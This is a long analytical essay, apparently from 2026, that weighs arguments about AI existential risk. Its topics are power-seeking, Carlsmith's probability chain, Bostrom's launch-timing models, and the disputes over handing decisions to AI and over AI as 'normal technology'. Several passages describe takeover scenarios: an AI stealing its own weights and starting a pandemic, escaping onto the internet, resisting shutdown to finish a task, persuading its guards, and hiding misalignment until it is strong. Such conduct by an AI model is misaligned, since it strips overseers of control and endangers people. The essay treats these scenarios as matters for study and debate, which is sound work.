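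Carlsmith had considered a similar objection in his report. He writes that most people never try to start a billion-dollar company but would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. How much power people seek depends partly on how easily they can get it, and an AI far more capable than its makers might get it very easily.

Tarsney's mathematical treatment gives this some support. He models an agent that always picks whatever best serves its goals, and assumes that an observer knows nothing about those goals. He finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that an observer often can't say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a fortune might be better for one purpose and an army for another. The theory predicts most about the agents that people worry about, those with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

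None of this removes Thorstad's moral objection to robbing the bank. He says he would refuse even if he were certain to succeed. So whether a very capable AI would take the check depends on how much it cares about the people it would harm, and instrumental convergence doesn't determine how much it cares.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI will seek power. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down or enter a room that gives it a choice of nine other outcomes. If ten different rewards are assigned at random to the ten outcomes, then nine times out of ten the best outcome is in the room, and the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a far more general result, that for most ways of distributing the rewards, an agent does at least as well by keeping more options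 open.

Thorstad objects by adding a place called Dreamland. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and the room still has nine, the best outcome is in Dreamland ten times out of eleven. If the theorem really predicts behaviour, engineers can make an AI safe by adding enough of these harmless states. A clever agent would presumably notice that the states are much alike, but the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do in any case.

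This criticism of the theorem seems right, but it weakens Russell's coffee robot example less, because the robot has a reason to stay on however one counts the states. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of convergence that doesn't use randomly chosen goals, but it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

### Amodei's criticism of the single goal

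In January 2026, Amodei complained that pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about these systems turn out to be wrong.

He most directly attacks the assumption that an AI pursues one narrow goal and works out everything else as a means to it. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that a model absorbs a vast range of humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", from the human writing used in pre-training. Later training mostly selects among these personas. It can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

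Defenders of the older argument answer that the number of goals is irrelevant. An AI with the goal of making paperclips and staples has as much use for factories as one with the goal of making only paperclips. They talk about a single goal to make the reasoning easier to follow. This answers the objection about a single goal, but not Amodei's point about methods. A person with a hundred goals can still refuse to steal for any of them, and training might give an AI similar limits. Defenders expect such limits to stop working as AI becomes better at achieving its goals, which is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet.

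Amodei still thinks the danger is real. AI models develop strange behaviour for many reasons, and he expects some of it to be persistent, coherent and destructive. A model might learn from science fiction to rebel, decide that humanity deserves extermination for how it treats animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. He calls these weird psychological states, and none of them is exactly power-seeking.

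His version needs fewer assumptions than Bostrom's but supports a weaker conclusion. He claims only that misalignment has a real chance of happening, and denies that first principles make it inevitable or even probable. MIRI calls human extinction the default outcome if governments don't intervene.

### Whether the AI would win

People who think a superintelligence would win often point to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans turned out, whereas people will have a good deal of control over how they build AI.

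Amodei asks readers to picture a new country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as anyone else. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. An AI version would have no bodies, but it could take control of robots or pay people to act for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of one such takeover. Their fictional AI, Sable, steals a copy of its own weights, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the virus seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and Sable knows that people will turn to AI for the cures. It later improves itself into a full superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one of many possible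 routes.

Kraus replies that intelligence isn't the same as power, and he argues that people could have stopped Sable at several points in the story. The company could have guarded the weights better, the laboratories could have tightened their security, and cheap AI monitors could have read Sable's messages. He also finds it implausible that the makers of an AI able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, would do no real safety testing and face no meaningful regulation. Real AI companies already test their models before release, as Amodei notes, and California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to be more open about safety.

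Sable would also have rivals. By the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, and people might use them for defence. Amodei warns that these agents may share training methods, or even descend from the same few models, and so could all fail in the same way at once. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Kraus thinks even imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent this.

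If the AI did win, the loss would probably last, because the AI would work to keep its power and would be more intelligent than the people trying to take it back. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

Humans could lose power to AI and still survive, and some people think a world run by AI might be good. Carlsmith takes this view seriously and says sharing power with AI may eventually be the right course. But he thinks people should choose it knowingly, rather than have it forced on them by machines they failed to control. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful because they expect a superintelligence with strange goals to have little reason to keep humans alive.

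### No second try

Engineers normally learn from failure. When a bridge collapses, investigators find the weak part and the next bridge is stronger. A superintelligence that went wrong might leave nobody able to investigate and try again. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler gives the example of a system that escapes from its developers' computers and spreads across the internet like a virus, after which no one can unplug it.

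Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into Before, when no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, and After, when one could do so if it preferred to. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, they argue that developers have to align the system Before and rely on that work holding up After, in conditions where they have never been able to test it thoroughly. They compare this to launching a space probe, whose faults may appear only when it is too far away to repair. They also compare it to computer security, except that the attacker looking for holes may be the system itself.

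Proponents of this argument treat alignment as decisive because humanity may not survive the first serious failure. With most technologies, people can improve on a poor first attempt, even if it loses money and perhaps kills people.

Kraus questions the clean break between the two periods. If AI improves gradually, each generation can help people align the next, and the last system tested Before may be very like the first one After. Carlsmith also expects warning shots, smaller failures that lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws. He thinks such corrections could avert catastrophe. They might come too late, however, if AI starts to automate its own development. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after release because it isn't yet strong enough to gain from misbehaving.

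Yudkowsky and Soares have little faith in using AI to solve alignment. They say an AI clever enough to find the solution would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus calls this second claim rather bold, and it does seem too strong, because researchers can test a proposal on weaker systems and throw out the ones that fail. But they can't run the final test safely. How useful the earlier tests are depends on how much the final system differs from earlier ones, and no one knows that yet.

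In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the focus on alignment is a mistake. He thinks the basic danger is that superintelligence would confer great power and make dangerous technologies easier to build, even if no AI ever went rogue. He also argues that much alignment work, though well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds the risk that the people who control the superintelligence could use it to take over. On these views, alignment may be necessary for survival but can't guarantee it.

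### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming that the premises before it are true, so the probabilities can validly be multiplied.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that will | 40% | 20.8% |
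| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. It is very sensitive to the two premises he rated at 40%, which concern how difficult alignment is and whether the damage grows into a full takeover. Neither 80% nor 20% would be an obviously unreasonable estimate for these premises, but setting both to 80% gives 20.6%, sixteen times the 1.3% that results from setting both to 20%.

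Carlsmith found much the same when he tried low and high values for all the premises and got results from about 1% to 40%. He admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain and leaves the rest unchanged gets 9.9%.

Critics of this method say that splitting a claim into many steps lowers the estimated probability. People are reluctant to rate any step close to 100%, so every extra step tends to shrink the product. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while twelve give 7%, even if the twelve describe the same event in more detail. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy".

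People may also fail to adjust their estimates properly as they go down the list of premises. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, alignment would have proved hard and the authorities would have failed to respond well, so a full takeover should look more likely than it does now. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance if someone built such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like this.

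He tried to correct for the number of steps by redoing the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. This gives 4.6%, or about 5% again. This is a weak check, because he deliberately kept his figures consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. He also points out that a shorter argument can obscure conditions that all have to hold.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. For six equally likely steps to give a combined probability of 90%, each would need a probability above 98%. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus thinks such confidence is premature while so much about alignment and takeover remains unknown, though he considers even a "small" chance of extinction too high. Carlsmith also doubted his own figure,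 because most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it, and he expected this to distort his judgement in ways he couldn't fully correct.

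## The hopes placed in AGI

A 5% chance of catastrophe would stop most engineering projects. People keep building AI partly because they expect a rival to build it if they don't, but also because many of them think AGI would do more good than any earlier invention.

### Cures and abundance

The best-known version of this hope is Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, and he hoped for similar gains against mental illness and poverty. In September 2026 he still expected great benefits from AI, including "a world of abundance" and a revival of democracy. He said he was impatient partly because his father had died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

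OpenAI's charter commits the company to making AGI benefit all of humanity, and Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that he expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, now describes the hopes for it in detail. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes possible treatments that regrow the neurons destroyed by Alzheimer's disease, kill every cell of a tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy, and return old people to youthful health. Bostrom also thinks an aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons, so building it would remove some threats to human survival but add the risk from superintelligence itself.

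Amodei calls the system that would do all this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A biologist takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and can then work on only a few problems at a time. Developers can run as many copies of a trained model as their chips allow. Millions of copies could pursue thousands of separate ideas or divide up one large project, and recursive self-improvement would make their successors even better. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that he thinks such a system is likely if current trends last only another year or two.

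Faster thinking doesn't speed up everything. Cells need time to divide, and a trial of a cancer drug may have to run for years to find out whether the tumours come back. Amodei conceded this in 2024, which is partly why he predicted a century of progress in a decade rather than in a month. He says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. He thinks AI could shorten this, because a drug that works very well needs a smaller trial, and computer models might replace some tests on animals. Without reform, though, he expects more new drugs than the regulatory system can handle.

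These figures make his forecast demanding. If approval still takes seven or eight years, cures for most major diseases have to enter the drug pipeline by about 2029 to reach patients by 2036, the late end of his range.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, discusses the more general objection that an army of super-Einsteins might help surprisingly little, because science depends on facts that someone has to observe. He expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones. That seems the most likely outcome, but no one can predict from it how long a particular cure will take.

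### Results by late 2026

AI has made the most progress where these limits matter least. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. Kraus had picked solving this problem as a mark of very advanced AI. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, responded that AI could soon contribute more than the best people in nearly every field. Programming has changed as much. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

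This is good evidence that AI systems can do first-rate intellectual work quickly. It is much weaker evidence about medicine, because mathematicians can check a proof without waiting to see how patients respond. Amodei still writes about AI's effect on medicine in the future tense, and admits that nobody knows exactly how the acceleration will happen.

The promise to workers is less certain, because economic growth would not guarantee higher wages. Amodei points to teams of a few people who have built businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, but this example only shows gains for those few people. He thinks AI may cause lasting job losses and leave the economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", in which case governments might have to tax AI companies and pay many people an income. A year earlier, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) had noted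 that daily life changed little after computers learned to hold a conversation.

### The cost of delay

If AI will one day cure most diseases, then delaying it means that some people will die of diseases it would have cured. The investor Marc Andreessen put this harshly in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", where he called deaths that a prevented AI would have averted "a form of murder". He assumes that the AI would be safe. Bostrom's argument is more interesting because it allows for a large chance that the AI would kill everyone.

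Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and developing superintelligence to risky surgery. The surgery might kill her, but she will die without it, and if it works she gains many healthy years. About 170,000 people die every day, so he thinks it is a mistake to treat a world without superintelligence as the safe choice.

His simplest model gives people now alive an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, they would face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when

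(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The choice is usually when to launch AI rather than whether to launch it at all, so it is more useful to ask how much safer AI must become to justify waiting another year. Suppose a launch today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a successful launch would stop people dying of the usual causes. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's population would die during a year of waiting. The wait would save lives on balance if safety research that year cut the risk from 10% to below about 9.3%.

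| Who counts | Share of living people who die in the year | Cut in risk that justifies the wait |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at the real death rate | 0.75% | 0.7 percentage points |
| People now alive, at the rate in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 2.3 points |
| People now alive and 100 future people for each of them | 0.75% | 0.007 points |

Bostrom's rate is higher because he assumes that people with 40 years left to live die at a rate of one in forty each year. The true rate is about a third of that because most people alive are young, so his model overstates the harm of short delays.

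Even so, he doesn't recommend launching regardless of the risk. In his models, a delay of several years is usually best when the starting risk is high. The best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it, since researchers learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. He also notes that people would disagree about the date, because someone who is old or gravely ill has more to gain from an early launch than a healthy twenty-year-old. Unlike a heart patient who takes a risk only for herself, however, whoever launches a superintelligence takes the risk for everybody.

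The argument can reverse in the last row of the table. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, and if those people count as much as the living, even a tiny gain in safety would outweigh the deaths during a year's delay. With a hundred future people for each living one, the required gain is about a hundred times smaller. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper for the point that, on this view, very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. Waiting could still be wrong if each year without superintelligence added more risk than it removed, for example from an engineered virus that AI could have stopped.

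Bostrom deliberately leaves future people out of the 2026 calculation. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had planned to include them but that the analysis "might never get done". A reply to a reader under the paper's LessWrong posting, apparently his, adds that he wouldn't endorse the narrower view all things considered. It would therefore be a mistake to quote the 97%, which leaves out future people, as his advice. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

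*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity might rationally accept a few percent risk of catastrophe, and that selfish people who want to live should accept more. It adds that better safety methods could make a catastrophe more likely, because a company that would refuse to launch AGI at a 60% risk might go ahead at 30%.

### Why the same people hope and fear

An AI that could design a cure for any disease could probably also design a new disease. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". People who hope for AGI and people who fear it both believe that very capable AI is coming, and someone who doubts this has reason to discount predictions of miracle cures as well as predictions of extinction.

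The same people often both hope for AGI and fear it. TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* reports that Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, finds it odd that some leaders expect AI to be brilliant enough to find new solutions to the world's problems but unable to escape human controls.

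Bostrom allows, however, that a more limited medical AI might slow ageing before anyone builds AGI. He calculates that if people became confident ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait for AGI would be no worse for them than a wait of under ten years is now. Most of the reason to hurry would then disappear. Unfortunately, he doesn't estimate how likely such a slowdown is.

### The quarrel over ceding decisions to AI

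Even if superintelligence were aligned, people would have to settle how much to let it decide. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, raised this issue in an October lecture at Harvard, which he adapted as OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, speaking only for himself. He imagined a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than any person, even one helped by AI. Human managers would slow the company down, so its owners would have a powerful incentive to remove them. Competitors would have to do the same, and people could lose control of the economy without anyone having chosen that outcome.

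Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls the unspoken expectation that AI will sideline humans the "silent consensus". He said people hold it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a big AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he thought it much better than his main fear, that everyone might die. A few people are more welcoming, including Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, who has said that "we should not resist succession".

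In November, the heads of the companies also criticized the idea of handing control to AI. Altman said that if curing cancer requires losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", that is "a terrible sales pitch". On November 22, Wang wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

Three days later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that such remarks were aimed at a view common inside Anthropic. Mills's sources said some employees there believe that humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once these are safe. Mills also cited past remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In his 2024 essay, Amodei raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems would distribute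 resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. But he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints his post in full. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that the answer to them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He called handing over governance "a terrible idea", but had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said this could save many lives, but he might want limits where it eliminates too many jobs or lets AI build its own successors. He accused some rival executives of repeating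 slogans like "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products".

Axios stood by its report. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

The executives hardly disagree about who should govern. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed that companies agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes. Amodei is right that all the companies sell products that take over more and more work. But his distinction between governing and doing tasks doesn't address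 Ball's example of an imaginary company that gives up control one sensible task at a time.

Amodei's post defended an earlier remark about autonomous weapons but did not mention the one about life-critical cases. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and finds other Anthropic leaders more explicit. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees about Amodei and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* complains that no company has a workable plan for staying in charge of superintelligence, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building it.

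Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* also objects to Amodei's appeal to democracy, arguing that a democratic process for a technology this important would start by asking whether to build it at all, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else. In a CBS interview in September, he suggested that a group of elected governments might eventually oversee the technology together, which he said would be "the work of years".

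## The view that AI is powerful but manageable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt a premise of the dispute over handing decisions to AI: that a machine able to take them over is coming. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

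Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, which has confused some readers. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), told him that anything on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. Narayanan said that he and Kapoor are not AI skeptics and that they disagree with the industry mostly about speed. As an example of the forecasts they object to, Mounk recalled that in 2017 someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and told him that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

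Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they have not tried to give probabilities. A person can agree with them about the median and still worry about Carlsmith's 5%. They reply that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three activities that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is the decision to use them. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the World Bank, use programming as an example. After researchers invented language models, companies built them into code editors, and individuals began to make simple apps. In a later stage, which Narayanan calls adaptation,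 everyone might have software tailored to them.

A better model doesn't necessarily speed up the later stages. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in a hospital. It used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one sign of sepsis, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly.

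Organisations also have to change before they gain much from a new technology. The first factory owners to buy electric motors often replaced the steam engine and kept the old layout. The large gains came when owners redesigned their factories, nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. Some institutions barely change at all. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

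They conclude that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, and that the long process between a laboratory result and its effect on society gives people many chances to intervene. They wrote in 2025 that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. For example, the rules on drug trials would still apply after a model redesigned its own network.

The forecasting record of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives this view some support. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Before co-writing it, Kokotajlo published a forecast in 2021 of the world up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that his predictions about its effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction.

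The comparison with electricity has a weakness, however. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, but a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the redesigning, or learn a job as a new employee does and fit into the existing workplace. Laws and public distrust would still slow its adoption, but retraining people and reorganising offices would matter less. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that AI will spread slowly and rejects the idea that its progress has strict speed limits.

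### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world. A brilliant lawyer can't sell a client's house without the client's signature. Similarly, a company can use a very capable AI while limiting its access, monitoring what it does and keeping a way to shut it off. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of control.

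This view challenges the argument that survival depends on alignment. If people can control an AI with the wrong goals, those goals matter much less. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their opponents expect a system much more capable than the people guarding it to get past them, perhaps by persuading one of them to help.

For this reason, it matters how far AI can surpass people at tasks such as persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world mental tasks in which AI can far surpass humans, as it has in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

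Alexander replied that human abilities evolved for life on the African savanna, not for forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes the use of tools, and AI is one of them. Better AI would therefore improve human performance too. This is a fair description of how people work, but it makes the prediction harder to test, since a team that copied the AI's forecasts would always tie with it. A better test is whether people with an AI still do better than the AI alone.

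Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust plans that depend on keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call such plans "brittle" because they rely on a single chokepoint. If one capable model leaks, or one country refuses to cooperate, the defence fails everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means spreading defences across society, for example by fixing software flaws and strengthening protection against disease. These defences help no matter whose AI is attacking. The defences would do less against an AI that could defeat all of them at once, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect one.

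### The restatement of 2026

By the summer of 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were attaching a condition to their view. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" something breaks the continuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a change from 2025, when he and Kapoor had said that their argument would still hold if AI achieved self-improvement.

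In November, they and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University announced a research organisation called STABL. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view of AI's power, so they focus on slowing the growth of its capabilities. Other people see the obstacles clearly but treat existing institutions as fixed, and may resist self-driving cars even though they are safer than human drivers.

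Kapoor and colleagues want to do both. In medicine, for example, they accept that clinical trials would hold back an AI that designs drugs quickly, and then ask how to make drug testing faster.

They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and want early warning of it. They also count alignment as one of many defences. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and still think the pace will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They now agree more with people like Amodei about what AI will be able to do, but still disagree widely with them about the consequences.

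### Whether AGI is a coherent idea

Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in May 2025 that AGI "is not a milestone". Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, summarise the reason: no threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, goes further in the journal article *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*. He thinks the idea of AGI rests on three fallacies:

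- Machine intelligence can be general, without limits on what it covers.
- Machines that people build will have their own goals, desires and will to survive.
- Superior calculation will give a machine unlimited power over physical resources and institutions.

Mueller is right that no machine has unlimited intelligence. But AGI as most people define it only has to match a person's range of abilities, and people have limits too. The charge of treating machines like humans applies to anyone who assumes that an AI will crave power, but not to Russell's coffee robot example, which doesn't depend on that assumption.

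Mueller's last point is the strongest of the three, and it is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. Intelligence doesn't give anyone control of an army. But the claim that AI threatens human survival requires only that a machine have enough power to defeat the people trying to stop it. Someone who accepts everything Mueller says about the word "general" can still ask how much damage a particular system could do.

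In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and colleagues use a mathematical proof to argue that building human-like AI by machine learning is infeasible in practice. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she has time for and use any learning method, even one not yet invented. Her program passes if it is somewhat better than random guessing at responding to situations as a person might.

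Suppose she had a fast method that always found such a program when one existed. She could use it to distinguish data that a short program can reproduce perfectly from data on which no short program does better than chance, because the method would succeed on the first kind and fail on the second. But a fast way to distinguish them would also give fast solutions to a huge family of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. So she almost certainly has no such method, and the time she needs grows explosively as the situations become more complex.

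Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every possible pattern of situations and responses, but human behaviour is one particular pattern, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones. Similarly, no one knows a fast method for solving every sudoku of any size, but people regularly solve the ones in newspapers. Guerzhoy adds that such a proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for real learning systems picking up some patterns more easily than others.

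This rebuttal seems right. Existing chatbots also respond sensibly to ordinary language far more often than random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues can say that the difficulty appears only when situations become complex enough, but the theorem gives no threshold for that complexity. Even a sound proof would be about imitating people, and an AI that finds new mathematics or breaks into computers doesn't need to think as people do.

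### How the predictions have fared

Slow adoption is the prediction that has held up best. Nearly four years after the launch of ChatGPT, only 37% of respondents to a McKinsey survey said AI had contributed to their operating profits, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. The 2026 survey covered 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. Its profit figure is an imperfect measure of adoption, because a company can use AI heavily but pass the savings on to its customers, and because tiny and huge gains count the same.

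Older evidence shows how AI can be widely used yet have little effect on productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive, the economy gains 0.125% to 0.875%. People have used AI much more since then, so these figures are a poor guide to its effect today.

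Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which offer solutions to 377 unresolved questions in mathematics, with a bank whose chatbot still can't handle a funds transfer. It also reports that Anthropic has started a joint venture, Ode, which places engineers inside companies outside the technology industry to help them use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since people are being paid to do the slow work of adoption, but the venture could also make adoption faster than they expect. Programming has already changed very quickly, at least inside the AI companies, where engineers can test the output and don't need a regulator's permission to use it.

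The mathematical results count against the claim that AI can leave people far behind in only a few kinds of mental work. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that a computer can check a proof, so mathematics falls on the easy side of their chasm. That may explain the results, but mathematics is real intellectual work, and in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave chess as their example of AI's superiority. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI has already falsified their two specific predictions or soon will. The prediction about persuasion is hard to settle, because an ethical experiment cannot try to talk people into seriously harming themselves.

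In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. A year later, Amodei thought it was starting to happen. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of how much AI research agents could do alone. Agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

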